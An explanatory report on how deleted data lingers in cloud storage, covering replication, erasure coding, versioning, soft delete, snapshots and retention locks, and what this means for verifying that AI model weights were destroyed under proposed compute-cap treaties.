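# Residual copies of deleted data in cloud storage, and what they mean for confirming that AI model weights are gone

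## Where model weights sit in the cloud and what "deleted" can mean

Cloud storage is space that a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft rents out on its own disks and tapes. Customers write and read files over a network and never see the machines. When a customer deletes a file, it usually disappears from the customer's view at once, but the stored bits disappear later, at different times in different places. Copies can remain for days or months on the extra disks used to protect against hardware failure, among earlier versions of the file, or in backups. A residual copy is any copy of data, whole or partial, that still exists after its owner has asked for deletion.

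For most customers, residual copies are a matter of privacy law and good data management. They matter more when the file holds the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model from one surviving copy as well as from the original.

Whether anyone needs to confirm that weights are gone depends on what a rule requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, some of which would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Such a cap can leave existing models above the limit in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),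 a research group in Berkeley, prohibits new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people go on using current models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same number but bans the "possession and use" of systems above it along with their development, and a developer could hardly comply without destroying weights it already had. The difference is large in practice, since MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites a 2025 estimate of about 30 models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in both texts. If states chose destruction, they would want evidence of it from one another, and Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" in *The Closing Window* (2026). An inspector or rival state that wants such evidence is a verifier.

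### The size of a weights file

Training a neural network means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network's outputs are good enough. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues. A weights file is little more than a list of these numbers in a fixed order, with labels showing which part of the network each group belongs to. The program that runs the network is short by comparison, and the general design is often public, so the file contains most of what the developer paid for.

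Its size follows from the number of weights and the space each one takes. Developers commonly store a weight as a 16-bit number, which occupies two bytes. For a model with one trillion weights:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

At one byte per weight the same model takes 1 TB, and at four bytes 4 TB. A developer can shrink a copy by rounding the weights more coarsely, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. Leading closed developers generally do not publish parameter counts, so 2 TB is a working estimate for a frontier model. It is of the right order of magnitude, since Barnett gives about 1 TB for the top open models, whose weights anyone may download. A checkpoint, which is a copy saved during or after training, often includes extra training state and can be several times larger.

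A two-terabyte weights file fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes up a tiny share of a cloud provider's storage. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) says its S3 storage service holds more than 700 trillion items and hundreds of exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Even if the total were only 100 exabytes, the weights file would be one part in 50 million, too small for anyone to detect from how full the provider's disks are.

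The weights' small size matters even more because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train, while a cluster of a few such chips can run it. A forgotten copy on one disk therefore preserves nearly everything that a very expensive training run produced.

### Object storage, block storage, regions and zones

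Developers tend to keep weights for the long term in object storage, where a customer stores a whole file under a name and retrieves it by that name through a web request. S3, which AWS launched in March 2006, is the best-known object storage service. AWS's *Amazon S3 objects overview* defines an object as a key (the name), a version ID and a value (the contents). Customers group objects in containers called buckets. Since the key and version ID together identify an object, one name can refer to several stored versions, which makes it less clear what a request to delete that name removes.

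A 2 TB file fits in one Amazon S3 object. The size limit was 5 TB until December 2025, when AWS raised it to 50 TB (*Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB*, 2025). But developers often split weights over many smaller files to make loading easier, so an inspector should not expect to find one large object with an obvious name.

With block storage, the provider gives a rented computer a virtual disk divided into numbered blocks of fixed size. The customer's operating system records which blocks belong to which file, while the provider's systems handle only blocks. If an engineer copies the weights onto such a disk to run the model and then deletes the file, the operating system removes its record of the file, and the provider may see only a small change to a disk that is still in use. Weights typically pass through block storage, or through drives inside the rented machine, on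 their way from object storage to the chips.

Providers spread all of this over regions and availability zones. A region is a geographic area, and an availability zone is one or more data centers within it, with separate power and networking, so that a fire or flood in one zone should leave the others running. S3 stores data in at least three zones by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Storage Classes*. A customer can choose a cheaper class that keeps data in a single zone, and can also copy data to other regions. ITPro's *After 20 years, simplicity remains the 'singular most important aspect'* (2026) puts the number of zones worldwide at 123. If S3's data were spread evenly over them, each zone would hold at least 800 petabytes, or some 400,000 times the size of the weights file. In 2006 the whole service could hold one petabyte, or about 500 such files.

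The zone and machine that store the weights can both change. Google Cloud automatically moves customer data between systems or facilities when hardware, software or network conditions affect performance, within the limits of the customer's settings. AWS sells a storage class that moves an object to a cheaper tier after 30 days without access and to another after 90. The customer reads the object in the same way throughout. If an inspector asked which disks hold the weights, the provider might be unable to answer, and any answer could be out of date within weeks.

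Google Cloud distinguishes between active and backup systems, and the distinction holds well enough for other providers. Active systems are the production servers that handle live reads and writes, with several copies of the data on arrays of disks. Backup systems take full and partial copies of the active systems on daily, weekly and monthly cycles, and keep them for a set time so that Google can rebuild after a disaster. A deletion changes the active systems first, so a backup made last week still holds the data it copied then.

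All these arrangements are meant to prevent data loss. AWS designs S3 to exceed 99.999999999% durability, which implies an expected loss of fewer than one object in 100 billion each year. That figure is a design goal, whereas for availability (whether the service responds) AWS gives both a design goal of 99.99% and a lower contractual level of 99.9% for its standard class. Google's account of its deletion process, last updated in May 2024, likewise mixes commitments with goals and typical durations. It also states that practice may change and refers customers to a separate data processing addendum for the contractual terms. A verifier would have to know whether it was relying on a commitment, a goal or a typical duration.

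### One file from upload to delete request

Suppose a developer uploads a 2 TB weights file to an S3 bucket. AWS accepts at most 5 GB in a single upload request, so the file must be sent in at least 400 parts, which S3 then joins into one object. If the upload stops partway, the parts already sent can stay in storage without showing up as a file.

Once the upload succeeds, the object is stored redundantly across at least three zones. The system may keep full copies, called replicas, in step with the original, or it may use erasure coding, which splits the data into pieces and adds spares so that a subset can rebuild the whole. The customer doesn't request or see the individual copies or fragments.

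The developer's own settings create more copies. S3 can replicate objects to another account or region, and it can move rarely used ones to archive classes that AWS markets to firms that keep records for seven to ten years or longer. If the developer has turned on versioning and later uploads an improved model under the same name, the earlier weights remain as an old version. A snapshot, which saves the state of a virtual disk at one moment, includes any weights on that disk. A scheduled backup may copy the weights to a separate vault or to tape, and a retention lock may prevent anyone from deleting them before a set date. Google Cloud's own backup cycle adds copies that customers did not request. Outside the storage account, there are also training checkpoints and copies on every machine that runs the model for users.

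Then the developer asks for deletion. On Google Cloud, the target can be a single resource, a whole project or an entire account. The system quickly confirms the request, and the target's name disappears from the listing. Depending on the settings, the data may first enter a soft delete period, when it is hidden but recoverable. Replicas are normally deleted too, but old versions, snapshots, backups, locked copies and anything in another account may remain, either because the request didn't cover them or because they are meant to survive deletion.

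### Three claims behind one word

A developer that announces it has deleted the weights could mean that it can no longer reach them in its storage account. It could also mean that nobody, including the provider's own staff, can recover them from the provider's systems, or that no copy exists anywhere. Each of these claims implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it.

Loss of access is the easiest to check. An inspector who sits with the customer's administrator can list every object and version, look for snapshots and locks, and try to read the file. The inspector also needs the provider's documentation on versions, soft delete and retention, since these settings determine whether an empty listing means the customer can no longer recover the file. The check covers only the accounts the customer has disclosed.

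Whether anyone could still recover the data from the provider's systems depends on how fast deletions reach the replicas, when the last backup expires, when new data overwrites the old blocks, and what happens to retired drives. Customers cannot see these details, so the evidence consists of published timelines, contract terms, auditors' reports, and occasional findings by outside researchers. Data can also become unrecoverable while it is still on disk. Google says it uses cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. This works only if no copy of the key survives.

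Providers write these documents for customers who want their data gone and worry that the provider might keep it. But under a rule requiring a frontier model's destruction, the developer has a reason to keep a copy, and it could copy the weights elsewhere before sending a genuine delete request. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so its word as the provider would add little independent evidence of deletion.

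No storage provider can vouch that no copy exists anywhere. The relevant evidence concerns the rest of the developer's operations: where training and serving took place, what the logs record, whether any cryptographic proof can tie a set of machines to a known state, and what employees would tell an interviewer. Barnett points out that ordinary training already leaves many instances of the weights on different chips and numerous checkpoints. He adds that even tamper-proof logs might not settle the matter, because someone could extract weights through a hardware side channel (unintended leakage such as power use), which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Courts have so far accepted less evidence. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), US orders to delete a model depend on the firm's own certification, sworn under penalty of perjury. One such order in 2024 barred a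 retailer from using facial recognition in its stores and pharmacies for five years and gave it 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, with a sworn statement as confirmation.

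## How replication multiplies a file and how a delete reaches every copy

A developer can confirm that it deleted only the copies of a model it knows about. Even without backups or snapshots, the storage system spreads the file over many drives, and one delete request has to reach every piece.

### What happens during a write

Once the uploaded parts of the weights file arrive, S3's storage software divides the data further, adds redundant pieces and writes all the pieces to different drives in different zones. Amazon engineer Andy Warfield said in dbt Labs' *How Amazon S3 works (w/ Andy Warfield)* that some of the largest customers have data on millions of drives, and that most drives hold data from several customers.

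Most of these are spinning hard disks, which are cheap but slow, so spreading the data across many of them also makes it faster to read. According to 2 Minute Streaming's *how AWS S3 serves 1 petabyte per second*, one hard drive reads at most about 300 MB per second. At that speed, one drive would need almost two hours to read the 2 TB weights file, while 20,000 drives working in parallel could in principle read it in under a second.

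Spreading data over many disks makes it impractical to remove the data by removing hardware. In Microsoft's *Data security Q&A with John Molesky, Azure Security Engineering* (2017), Molesky says that when a customer uploads something it should not have, Microsoft cannot take physical disks out of service because the data is spread over many of them. An inspector who asked a provider to pull out and shred the drives holding the weights would probably get the same answer, since those drives would also hold other customers' files.

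The system confirms a write only after it has stored the data redundantly. Microsoft's Azure waits for three copies in its basic option, and Google Cloud Storage waits until the data is in at least two zones. All three providers then check the stored data against checksums (short values computed from the contents) and repair damage from the redundant pieces. Warfield describes fleets of processes that do this constantly because disks fail all the time. A repair writes the lost piece to a new drive, but the failed drive may still hold the old piece, so the longer the file is stored, the more drives have held part of the weights.

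### Full copies and fragments

The simplest protection is to keep full copies. Three copies of the weights file take up 6 TB, and the file survives the loss of any two. Erasure coding gives similar protection in much less space. Bhatia (2025), in *Understanding erasure coding*, describes the scheme that the storage company Backblaze uses, which splits a file into 17 pieces, computes three extra pieces of the same size, and puts each of the 20 on a separate drive. Any 17 pieces are enough to rebuild the file, so three drives can fail without loss. Four full copies also tolerate three failures, but they take up four times the file's size instead of about 1.2 times.

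The extra pieces, called parity, work like a sum. If a system stores 3 and 5 together with their total, 8, it can recover any one of the three from the other two. When there are several parity pieces, each is a sum of the data with different weights. Each surviving piece gives one equation, and engineers choose the weights so that any large enough set of equations has exactly one solution, the original data.

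For illustration, suppose a provider cuts the weights file into 48 MB sections. The system splits each section into six data fragments of 8 MB and computes three parity fragments of the same size. These nine fragments form a stripe.

2 TB ÷ 48 MB ≈ 41,667 stripes

41,667 stripes × 9 fragments ≈ 375,000 fragments

375,000 fragments × 8 MB = 3 TB

Any six fragments of a stripe are enough to rebuild it. If the provider places three fragments of every stripe in each of three zones, it can lose a whole zone and still rebuild each stripe from its six remaining fragments.

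If a file is stored as three full copies, a delete that misses one copy leaves the entire model. With six-plus-three coding, a delete that reaches only one of the three zones also leaves enough to rebuild the entire model, because the other two zones still hold six fragments of each stripe. A delete that misses only one zone leaves three fragments per stripe, too few to rebuild the stripe.

Fewer than six fragments can still contain readable data, however, because erasure coding protects against loss but doesn't hide the contents. In the usual arrangement, the data fragments are unaltered slices of the stored file, so one surviving data fragment holds a sixth of its stripe, which is 8 MB or about four million weights at two bytes each. A single parity fragment contains only a mixture of the six slices. If a tenth of all fragments survived at random, on average only about three of the 41,667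 stripes could be rebuilt, but roughly a tenth of the data could be read directly from the surviving data fragments. A network missing nine-tenths of its weights would almost certainly be useless as it stood. Scattered leftovers are therefore much less worrying than one complete copy, so it matters where a provider uses each method.

The fragments are also usually encrypted, so they are unreadable without the key. AWS has encrypted every new S3 upload since January 2023, and Google Cloud encrypts stored customer data too.

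Fragments can also exist outside the main storage service. Brooker (2023), who worked on the storage behind AWS's Lambda computing service, describes using erasure coding to speed up reads from a cache, a temporary store for frequently used data. The system splits an item into five pieces, requests all five and uses the first four that arrive. An inspector should therefore ask about caches as well as the bucket.

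### Redundancy at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The table lists the main options in the current versions of AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, Microsoft's guide to Azure redundancy, and Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*. The durability figures are annual design goals or advertised levels. Eleven nines means 99.999999999%.

| Option | How the provider stores the data | Regions | Durability |
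|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Standard and most other S3 classes | Erasure-coded across at least three zones | One | 11 nines |
| S3 One Zone-IA | On several devices in one zone | One | 11 nines, but vulnerable to loss of the zone |
| Azure locally redundant (LRS) | Three copies, normally in one data center | One | 11 nines |
| Azure zone-redundant (ZRS) | Copies across three zones | One | 12 nines |
| Azure geo-redundant (GRS) | Three copies in each region | Two | 16 nines |
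| Azure geo-zone-redundant (GZRS) | Copies across three zones, plus three in a second region | Two | 16 nines |
| Google regional bucket | Erasure-coded across at least two zones | One | 11 nines |
| Google dual-region or multi-region bucket | Erasure-coded in at least two separate places | Two or more | 11 nines |

Azure's geo-redundant option keeps six copies, which would take the weights file to 12 TB if each were a full copy. According to Microsoft, this is the default for a new storage account, so a developer that never changed the setting could have its weights in two regions hundreds of miles apart. The customer can read the copies in the second region only if it has paid for read access or if the account has failed over, meaning that the second region has taken over from the first. An inspector who listed and opened files with the customer's ordinary credentials would therefore normally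 not be testing those copies.

S3 keeps data in one region unless the customer arranges otherwise. AWS places the zones in a region many kilometers apart but within 100 km of one another, so a regional disaster could destroy all of them. Google Cloud's durability target does not cover the physical destruction of a region, such as by war, so Google recommends storing data in two or more regions. The weights of a frontier model are expensive enough that a careful developer would probably follow this advice.

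The system copies data to a second region after it has confirmed the write. Google Cloud aims to copy 99.9% of new objects within an hour and all of them within 12 hours. Its premium option has a 15-minute target. Microsoft says its second region typically lags by less than 15 minutes, but it does not guarantee this by contract.

### From a delete request to free space

The provider keeps an index that links each file's name to the locations of its pieces, and a delete request acts on this index first. Microsoft's *Delete Blob*, which covers the command that removes an object, or blob, from Azure, states that a successful delete immediately removes the blob from the account's index and makes it inaccessible to clients, provided soft delete is off. Azure's reply then includes a field marking the deletion as permanent, which means the customer has no undelete option. The data can still be on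 the disks, though, as Molesky explained in 2017. Azure writes new data in sequence without overwriting the old data, so the old sectors become available for reuse. Molesky called this consistent with a log-structured file system, which always adds new data at the end of a log. S3's disk software, ShardStore, is also log-structured, according to *using scale to our advantage ... and yours (dive deep on amazon s3)*, tinfoil-knight's notes on an AWS talk.

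Many distributed systems first record a deletion with a marker, often called a tombstone, and remove the index entry later. Several servers hold copies of the entry, and one may be offline when the delete arrives. If the others erased their copies and kept no record of the deletion, the system could mistake the returning server's old entry for new data that the others had missed, and the deleted file would come back. The marker therefore spreads to every server that holds the entry, and the system discards both the entry and the marker only after allowing time for late servers to receive it.

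Google Cloud says it takes a similar step when a whole project is deleted. It sends a signal to every product that holds the project's resources, waits for each one to acknowledge it, and repeats the signal if necessary. A record of these acknowledgments would show a verifier that the order to delete had reached each product, but not that each product had finished deleting.

Deletes also take time to reach another region. Azure's geo-redundant storage removes a blob's index entry in the main region immediately and in the second region afterwards. If the main region failed in between and the second took over, a recently deleted blob could in principle reappear. The interval is normally short, so this is a minor risk for an inspection days later.

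Once the index no longer refers to the data, garbage collection can reclaim the space. Google Cloud uses a method called mark-and-sweep, in which the collector marks every piece of data that live records refer to, then frees the space held by unmarked data. The collector can do this without wiping anything. In most Google Cloud products the old bits stay in place until new data overwrites them, though Cloud Storage, the company's object storage service, also destroys the encryption keys.

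### Why compaction has to wait

Garbage collection is straightforward when a large stretch of disk contains nothing but deleted data. In practice, deleted and live data usually sit side by side. To free the space, the system must copy the live data to a new location and release the whole of the old stretch, a process called compaction. Its cost depends on how much of the stretch is still live. If that share is *u*, the system must rewrite this much data for each byte it frees:

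*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

When 90% of the data stored together is live, the system rewrites nine bytes for each byte it frees. At 50% it rewrites one byte, and at 10% about a ninth of a byte. Waiting until more of the neighboring data has been deleted therefore means much less rewriting for each byte freed.

Suppose the disks are organized in 1 GB segments and each 8 MB fragment of the weights file shares its segment with other customers' live data. Removing one fragment by compaction would mean rewriting the other 992 MB. Removing all 375,000 fragments this way would mean rewriting about 372 TB to free 3 TB. Google Cloud gives the same reason for running major compactions of its structured tables at regular intervals instead of after each delete. It typically schedules weeks for completing deletion from active systems.

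A provider could instead overwrite freed space with zeros as soon as a customer deleted something. According to an older account of Azure's design, Microsoft rejected this because it would slow the system significantly. Azure instead prevents customers from reading any disk location they have not already written to. This rule works well for its intended purpose of stopping one customer from reading another's leftover data. It does not restrict the provider's own staff who have direct access to the disks, and they are the people a verifier would worry about if the provider had also developed the model.

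When compaction moves a live fragment, the old copy also remains in the released segment until something overwrites it. Weights that have been stored for a year may therefore have left stale fragments in places the index no longer records. The delete request does not need to reach these fragments, since the system already treats their space as free, but they are still residual copies.

### Copies that a customer sends elsewhere

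Besides the copies that the storage system treats as parts of one object, customers can have new objects copied to a second bucket, in the same region or another one. Wilson (2017), in *Data Retention on Amazon S3 and Amazon Glacier*, described the S3 version of this feature as automatic and asynchronous, meaning that the copying happens after the original write. AWS calls the result a replica, but it is an independent object, and a delete in the source bucket often leaves it untouched.

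AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* gives different rules for different kinds of delete. If a customer deletes an object by name in a bucket that keeps old versions, S3 hides the object behind a delete marker and keeps the data as an earlier version. Under the current configuration format, S3 does not copy this marker to the destination bucket by default. AWS announced an option to copy it in November 2020, in *Amazon S3 Replication adds support for replicating delete markers*. If the customer deletes a particular version by its ID, S3 removes that version only from the source bucket, to protect customers against malicious deletions.

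| Replication feature | What happens in the source | Effect in the destination |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Replication | Customer deletes by name, without a version ID | None by default; the object is hidden if marker copying is on |
| S3 Replication | Customer deletes a specific version | None |
| S3 Replication | An automatic expiry rule deletes the object | None |
| Azure object replication | Customer deletes the current blob | The blob becomes an earlier version there too, with its data intact |
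| Azure object replication | Customer deletes a blob that a retention policy protects in the destination | The delete may fail to carry over |
| Google Cloud cross-bucket replication | Customer deletes an object | None |

The table describes S3's default behavior under the current configuration format. Rules in an older format do copy delete markers that result from a user's action. Where marker copying is on, S3 "behaves as if the object was deleted" in both buckets, according to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*, but the data remains in the destination as an old version. The 15-minute service commitment that AWS sells for replication does not cover marker copying, so a customer has no contractual assurance of when the object will disappear from view.

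Unlike S3 and Google Cloud's cross-bucket feature, Azure's object replication carries deletes across by default. But it requires versioning in both accounts, and an ordinary delete turns the current blob into an earlier version in each. A developer that deleted its weights this way would still have complete copies in two accounts, though neither would appear in the normal listing. With S3 or Google Cloud's feature, the destination copy would by default stay in the normal listing, visible to anyone who knew which bucket to open. AWS advises customers who want a deleted object back to look for it in the bucket that received the replicas.

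An inspector can find some of these buckets by reading the replication rules, which show where new objects go today. If the developer removed a rule last year, the copies it made are still there, but no current setting points to them. The destination may belong to a different account, or in Azure to a different organization, although Microsoft has blocked replication between organizations by default for accounts created since December 15, 2023. S3 does not automatically replicate an object that is itself a replica, which helps the inspector. If bucket A copies to B and B copies to C, weights uploaded to A stop at B unless someone starts a separate job to copy them further.

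A copy can also be hard to recognize once found, because its metadata may differ from the original's. Azure assigns a new version ID when a blob arrives in the destination, and Google Cloud does not preserve the original creation time, so two files with different dates and identifiers could be the same weights. A verifier would do better to compare the contents, for example by computing a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes). Comparing hashes would still miss a copy that someone had deliberately altered by rounding the weights or storing them in a different format.

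### The Dropbox files that came back

Deletion does not always work as designed. Around January 2017, users of Dropbox, the online file storage service, found files in their accounts that they had deleted years earlier. One user, alex b.35, reported in *deleted folder re appeared after a couple of years* that a folder deleted about two years before had returned with its files intact. iTnews' *Dropbox 'inadvertently' kept users' deleted files for up to 7 years* collected complaints about files between two and seven years old, and Fortune's *Dropbox Didn't Actually Delete Your 'Deleted' Files* (2017) gave a maximum of eight years.

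Ross S., a Dropbox employee, explained the cause in the same forum thread. He wrote that Dropbox normally removed deleted files from its servers within 60 days, but the affected files had "metadata inconsistencies", or errors in the records describing them. Dropbox had therefore quarantined the files and excluded them from permanent deletion until engineers could correct the records. While making the corrections, the engineers accidentally restored the files to users' accounts. He added that nobody had been able to access the files before they were restored, and that neither a hack nor a third party had caused the problem.

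Dropbox then deleted the files again automatically, except for those that users had edited since they reappeared. It also offered to restore them for anyone who asked within 30 days, so it must have kept recoverable copies for at least that long after the second deletion. Fortune asked how many files and customers were involved but got no immediate answer. The public information about the cause comes from Dropbox itself.

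For years, these files appeared to their owners to be gone, and an inspector looking at the accounts would have found nothing. The 60-day figure was accurate for ordinary files but wrong for those in quarantine, and only a mistake during the repair revealed the difference. This was one bug at a service aimed largely at individuals and offices, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen at AWS, Microsoft or Google. But the choice behind it was reasonable, and other storage engineers could easily make it. When the records about a piece of data disagree, deleting it risks destroying something a customer still needs, while keeping it seems harmless. A verifier should therefore ask the provider whether its deletion process ever sets items aside, and whether any part of the weights is among them.

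## Versions, soft delete, snapshots and retention locks

Dropbox kept its customers' deleted files by mistake, but most complete copies that survive a delete request in a cloud account exist because the customer chose a setting that keeps them or left the provider's default on. These copies should worry a verifier more than stray fragments on a disk, since the customer can usually restore the whole file with a command or two. They are also easier to find for someone who knows where to look.

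### How versioning hides a file

When a customer deletes an object by name in an S3 bucket with versioning on, S3 adds a delete marker, a placeholder with a name and a version ID but no data. The marker becomes the current version, and the older versions remain beneath it. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, a marker takes up only as many bytes as the object's name, so hiding 2 TB of weights might add 40 bytes to the bucket.

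To an ordinary user the object looks deleted, because S3 returns a "not found" error when they request it and omits it from the normal listing. According to AWS, only a separate request lists the markers and the versions behind them, which the web console offers as "Show versions". An inspector who already knows the object's name can also request it and look in the error response for a line identifying a delete marker. That line shows that someone deleted something under that name, but not whether any data remains.

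Removing the marker brings the file back. To destroy the data, the bucket's owner must delete each version by its ID. Suppose a developer split a 2 TB model's weights over 200 files and saved the set five times under the same names. The bucket then holds 1,000 versions, totaling 10 TB. Deleting the 200 files by name would add 200 markers and free no storage.

Azure and Google Cloud don't use delete markers, but the result is similar. Microsoft says that in a versioned Azure account, earlier versions of a deleted blob stay until someone deletes them directly or an automatic rule does. Changing a blob's metadata also creates a new version, so relabeling a weights file leaves an extra one behind. Google Cloud explains that in a bucket with versioning and soft delete on, deleting the live object makes it "noncurrent", and deleting the noncurrent object moves it into soft delete. Removing one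 file therefore takes two deletions and a wait for the soft-delete period to end.

### Soft delete and its defaults

Google Cloud introduced soft delete for Cloud Storage in March 2024 and turned it on for every new and existing bucket, with a recovery period of seven days. A customer can raise the period to 90 days or set it to zero, which turns the feature off. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* reports that accidental and malicious deletion had topped the data protection concerns in the company's customer surveys.

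During the soft delete period, nobody can read or change the object, and normal listings leave it out. The customer can list it with a special option or restore it, but cannot purge it early. Changing the period afterwards doesn't help, because the one set at the time of the delete still applies. A developer that wanted its weights gone quickly would have to set the period to zero, wait the 30 seconds Google Cloud allows for the change to take effect, and then delete them.

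Restoring soft-deleted weights creates a second copy. If someone restores them on day six of a seven-day retention period, Google Cloud creates a new live object in the same bucket with a new creation date and keeps the soft-deleted original until its period ends. An inspector who confirmed only that the original had expired on schedule could miss the restored copy.

In Azure, soft delete for blobs is on by default if the customer created the storage account through the web portal, and off if they used PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft. Customers can set the retention period from 1 to 365 days. Companies that run a lot of infrastructure usually create accounts by script, so many of them probably start without soft delete for blobs. Containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets, have a separate soft delete, and Microsoft's *Azure Blob storage* (2021) says it is on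 for seven days in accounts made through the portal. Soft delete for file shares (network drives) is on by default even in accounts made by script. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure file shares is now on by default* (2021) tells customers who automate account creation that their scripts must turn it off explicitly if they don't want it. An account made by script could therefore keep deleted file shares for a week but no deleted blobs.

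On Azure, writing zeros over the weights under the same name may not destroy them. If soft delete is on and versioning is off, Azure first saves the old contents as a hidden, soft-deleted snapshot, which can last up to a year. According to Microsoft, the account's resource logs don't record the creation of this snapshot, so an inspector reading them would see only the overwrite. If versioning is on as well, the old contents become a previous version and don't expire. Overwriting a blob in the archive tier, however, permanently deletes the old contents.

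Deleting a soft-deleted Azure blob a second time does not bring its expiry forward. According to Microsoft, deleting the entire storage account or writing a blob of a different type under the same name does make the soft-deleted blob unrecoverable, but this refers only to recovery by the customer.

S3 has no comparable waiting period for ordinary objects, so customers who want one turn on versioning or a retention lock. For snapshots of virtual disks, AWS offers a Recycle Bin, which holds deleted snapshots that match a rule the customer has written.

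| Service | Default | Periods a customer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage objects and buckets | On, 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off |
| Azure blobs | On for accounts made in the portal; off for accounts made with PowerShell or the command-line tool | 1 to 365 days, or off |
| Azure Backup | On, 14 days | 14 to 180 days |
| Amazon S3 objects | No soft delete; versioning serves the purpose | Until the customer deletes the versions |

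Azure Backup, Microsoft's backup service for Azure, now enforces soft delete in many regions. In five of them, including North Europe and East US 2, customers cannot turn it off for the service's main type of vault, whichever tool they use. In regions where enforcement is still in preview, Microsoft says customers can use older versions of its programming interface to disable soft delete and delete backups at once. So whether a backup of the weights can be permanently deleted immediately or only after two weeks may depend on the region and the age of the administrator's software. Deleted vaults also go into soft delete, but any snapshots they held for quick restores do not expire with them, and someone has to delete those by hand.

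### Incremental snapshots

Soft delete and versioning apply to named files, whereas a snapshot records a virtual disk's blocks, whatever files they belong to. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work*, the first snapshot of an EBS volume (AWS's name for a virtual disk) contains every block written so far. Each later snapshot stores only the blocks changed since the previous one and refers to older snapshots for the rest.

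Suppose a disk holds 2 TB of data, nearly all of it model weights. Snapshot A stores all 2 TB. The engineers then change 100 GB and take snapshot B:

Snapshot A stores 2,000 GB

Snapshot B stores 100 GB and refers to 1,900 GB in A

Total stored = 2,100 GB

If an administrator now deletes snapshot A, AWS removes only the data that no other snapshot refers to:

2,000 GB − 1,900 GB = 100 GB freed

Snapshot B is still a complete copy of the disk as it stood when B was taken. The 1.9 TB that came from A survives, and only the old contents of the 100 GB that changed are lost. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* states that a block disappears only once the customer has deleted every snapshot that refers to it. If the administrator had deleted B and kept A, the disk's original state would have survived instead.

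The list of snapshots can also mislead someone trying to work out how much data is stored. It shows each snapshot's full size, because AWS can rebuild the whole disk from any one of them. Snapshot B would appear as 2 TB although it added only 100 GB. The full size is the relevant figure for an administrator looking for snapshots that could restore the weights.

Deleting the file before taking the next snapshot may not help either. The operating system typically leaves a deleted file's blocks alone, so an incremental snapshot C taken after the deletion would store the few blocks that changed and refer to the rest, including those holding the weights. Anyone who restored C would see a disk without the file, but ordinary recovery software could probably find most of it, even if A and B had been deleted. If new data overwrote the old blocks before C was taken, C would not include them.

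Snapshots can also depend on each other across disks. If an engineer builds a second disk from snapshot A to run the model on another machine, snapshots of the second disk refer to A's data, and a search limited to the first disk's snapshots would miss them. When the second disk uses a different encryption key, or when the original snapshot came from another account, the new snapshot is a full, independent copy. Moving a snapshot to AWS's archive tier also makes it a full, independent copy, so snapshot B, which had stored 100 GB, would become a separate 2 TB copy.

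AWS sometimes refuses to delete a snapshot, most often because a machine image, a template for starting new rented computers, needs that snapshot of its main disk. The customer must first withdraw the image, and the console hides disabled images by default. Customers must use AWS's backup service to delete snapshots it made, and they cannot delete snapshots that another account owns. If a developer deletes a snapshot it has shared, the other accounts lose access to it, but any disk or full snapshot they had already made from it would presumably remain.

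### Retention locks and technical holds

A retention lock may prevent a customer from deleting versions and snapshots even after finding them all. Storage engineers also call this WORM storage, for "write once, read many", because nobody can change the data either. A legal hold, here meaning a setting on the stored data, gives the same protection without an end date. A company may apply one because a court has ordered it to preserve evidence, or for its own reasons.

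Who can lift a lock depends on its mode:

| Lock | Who can lift it early | What else ends it |
|---|---|---|
| S3 governance mode | Users with a special bypass permission | The end date |
| S3 compliance mode | Nobody, including the account's root user | The end date, or closing the AWS account |
| S3 legal hold | Any user with permission to place and remove holds | Nothing |
| Azure unlocked policy | Users who can edit or delete the policy | The end date |
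| Azure locked policy | Nobody, including administrators | The end date |
| Azure legal hold | Users who can clear the hold | Nothing |
| Google Cloud locked bucket policy | Nobody | The end date of each object |

Microsoft allows Azure retention policies of up to 146,000 days, or 400 years. A customer who has locked a policy can extend its retention period but not shorten it.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* says the only way to delete an object early in compliance mode is to delete the AWS account that holds it, a drastic step for a developer with many projects in one account. Azure and Google Cloud prevent this too. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* states that an attempt to delete a storage account fails if any container in it has a locked policy. Google Cloud uses a lien to block the deletion of a project that contains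 a locked bucket. According to Google Cloud, a customer can remove a locked policy only by deleting the bucket, which is possible only after every object in it has reached the end of its retention period.

Customers can't get locked data deleted early by opening a support ticket. When Saini (2025), in *how to delete a Immutable blob storage which is delete-protected*, asked on Microsoft's forum how to remove data under a locked Azure policy, a moderator on Microsoft's external staff answered that the customer would have to wait for the policy to expire. Backup software maker Veeam similarly warns its customers in *How Immutability Works* that neither the cloud provider's tools nor a request to technical support will remove locked backups from Azure.

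These descriptions cover how the products behave for customers. The provider still runs the disks, and an engineer with direct access to them could presumably destroy locked data if a government ordered it. Microsoft's documentation also doesn't specify what happens when an account stops paying, and refers customers to the normal retention terms of their contracts. Even with these exceptions, an inspector can be almost certain that a locked copy still exists. Microsoft hired Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, to assess its locks against US rules on financial records, and Cohasset found that they meet the storage requirements. AWS cites a Cohasset assessment too. Unlike most of what providers publish about deletion, these findings come from an outside firm, but they support the claim that locked data is retained, not that deleted data is gone.

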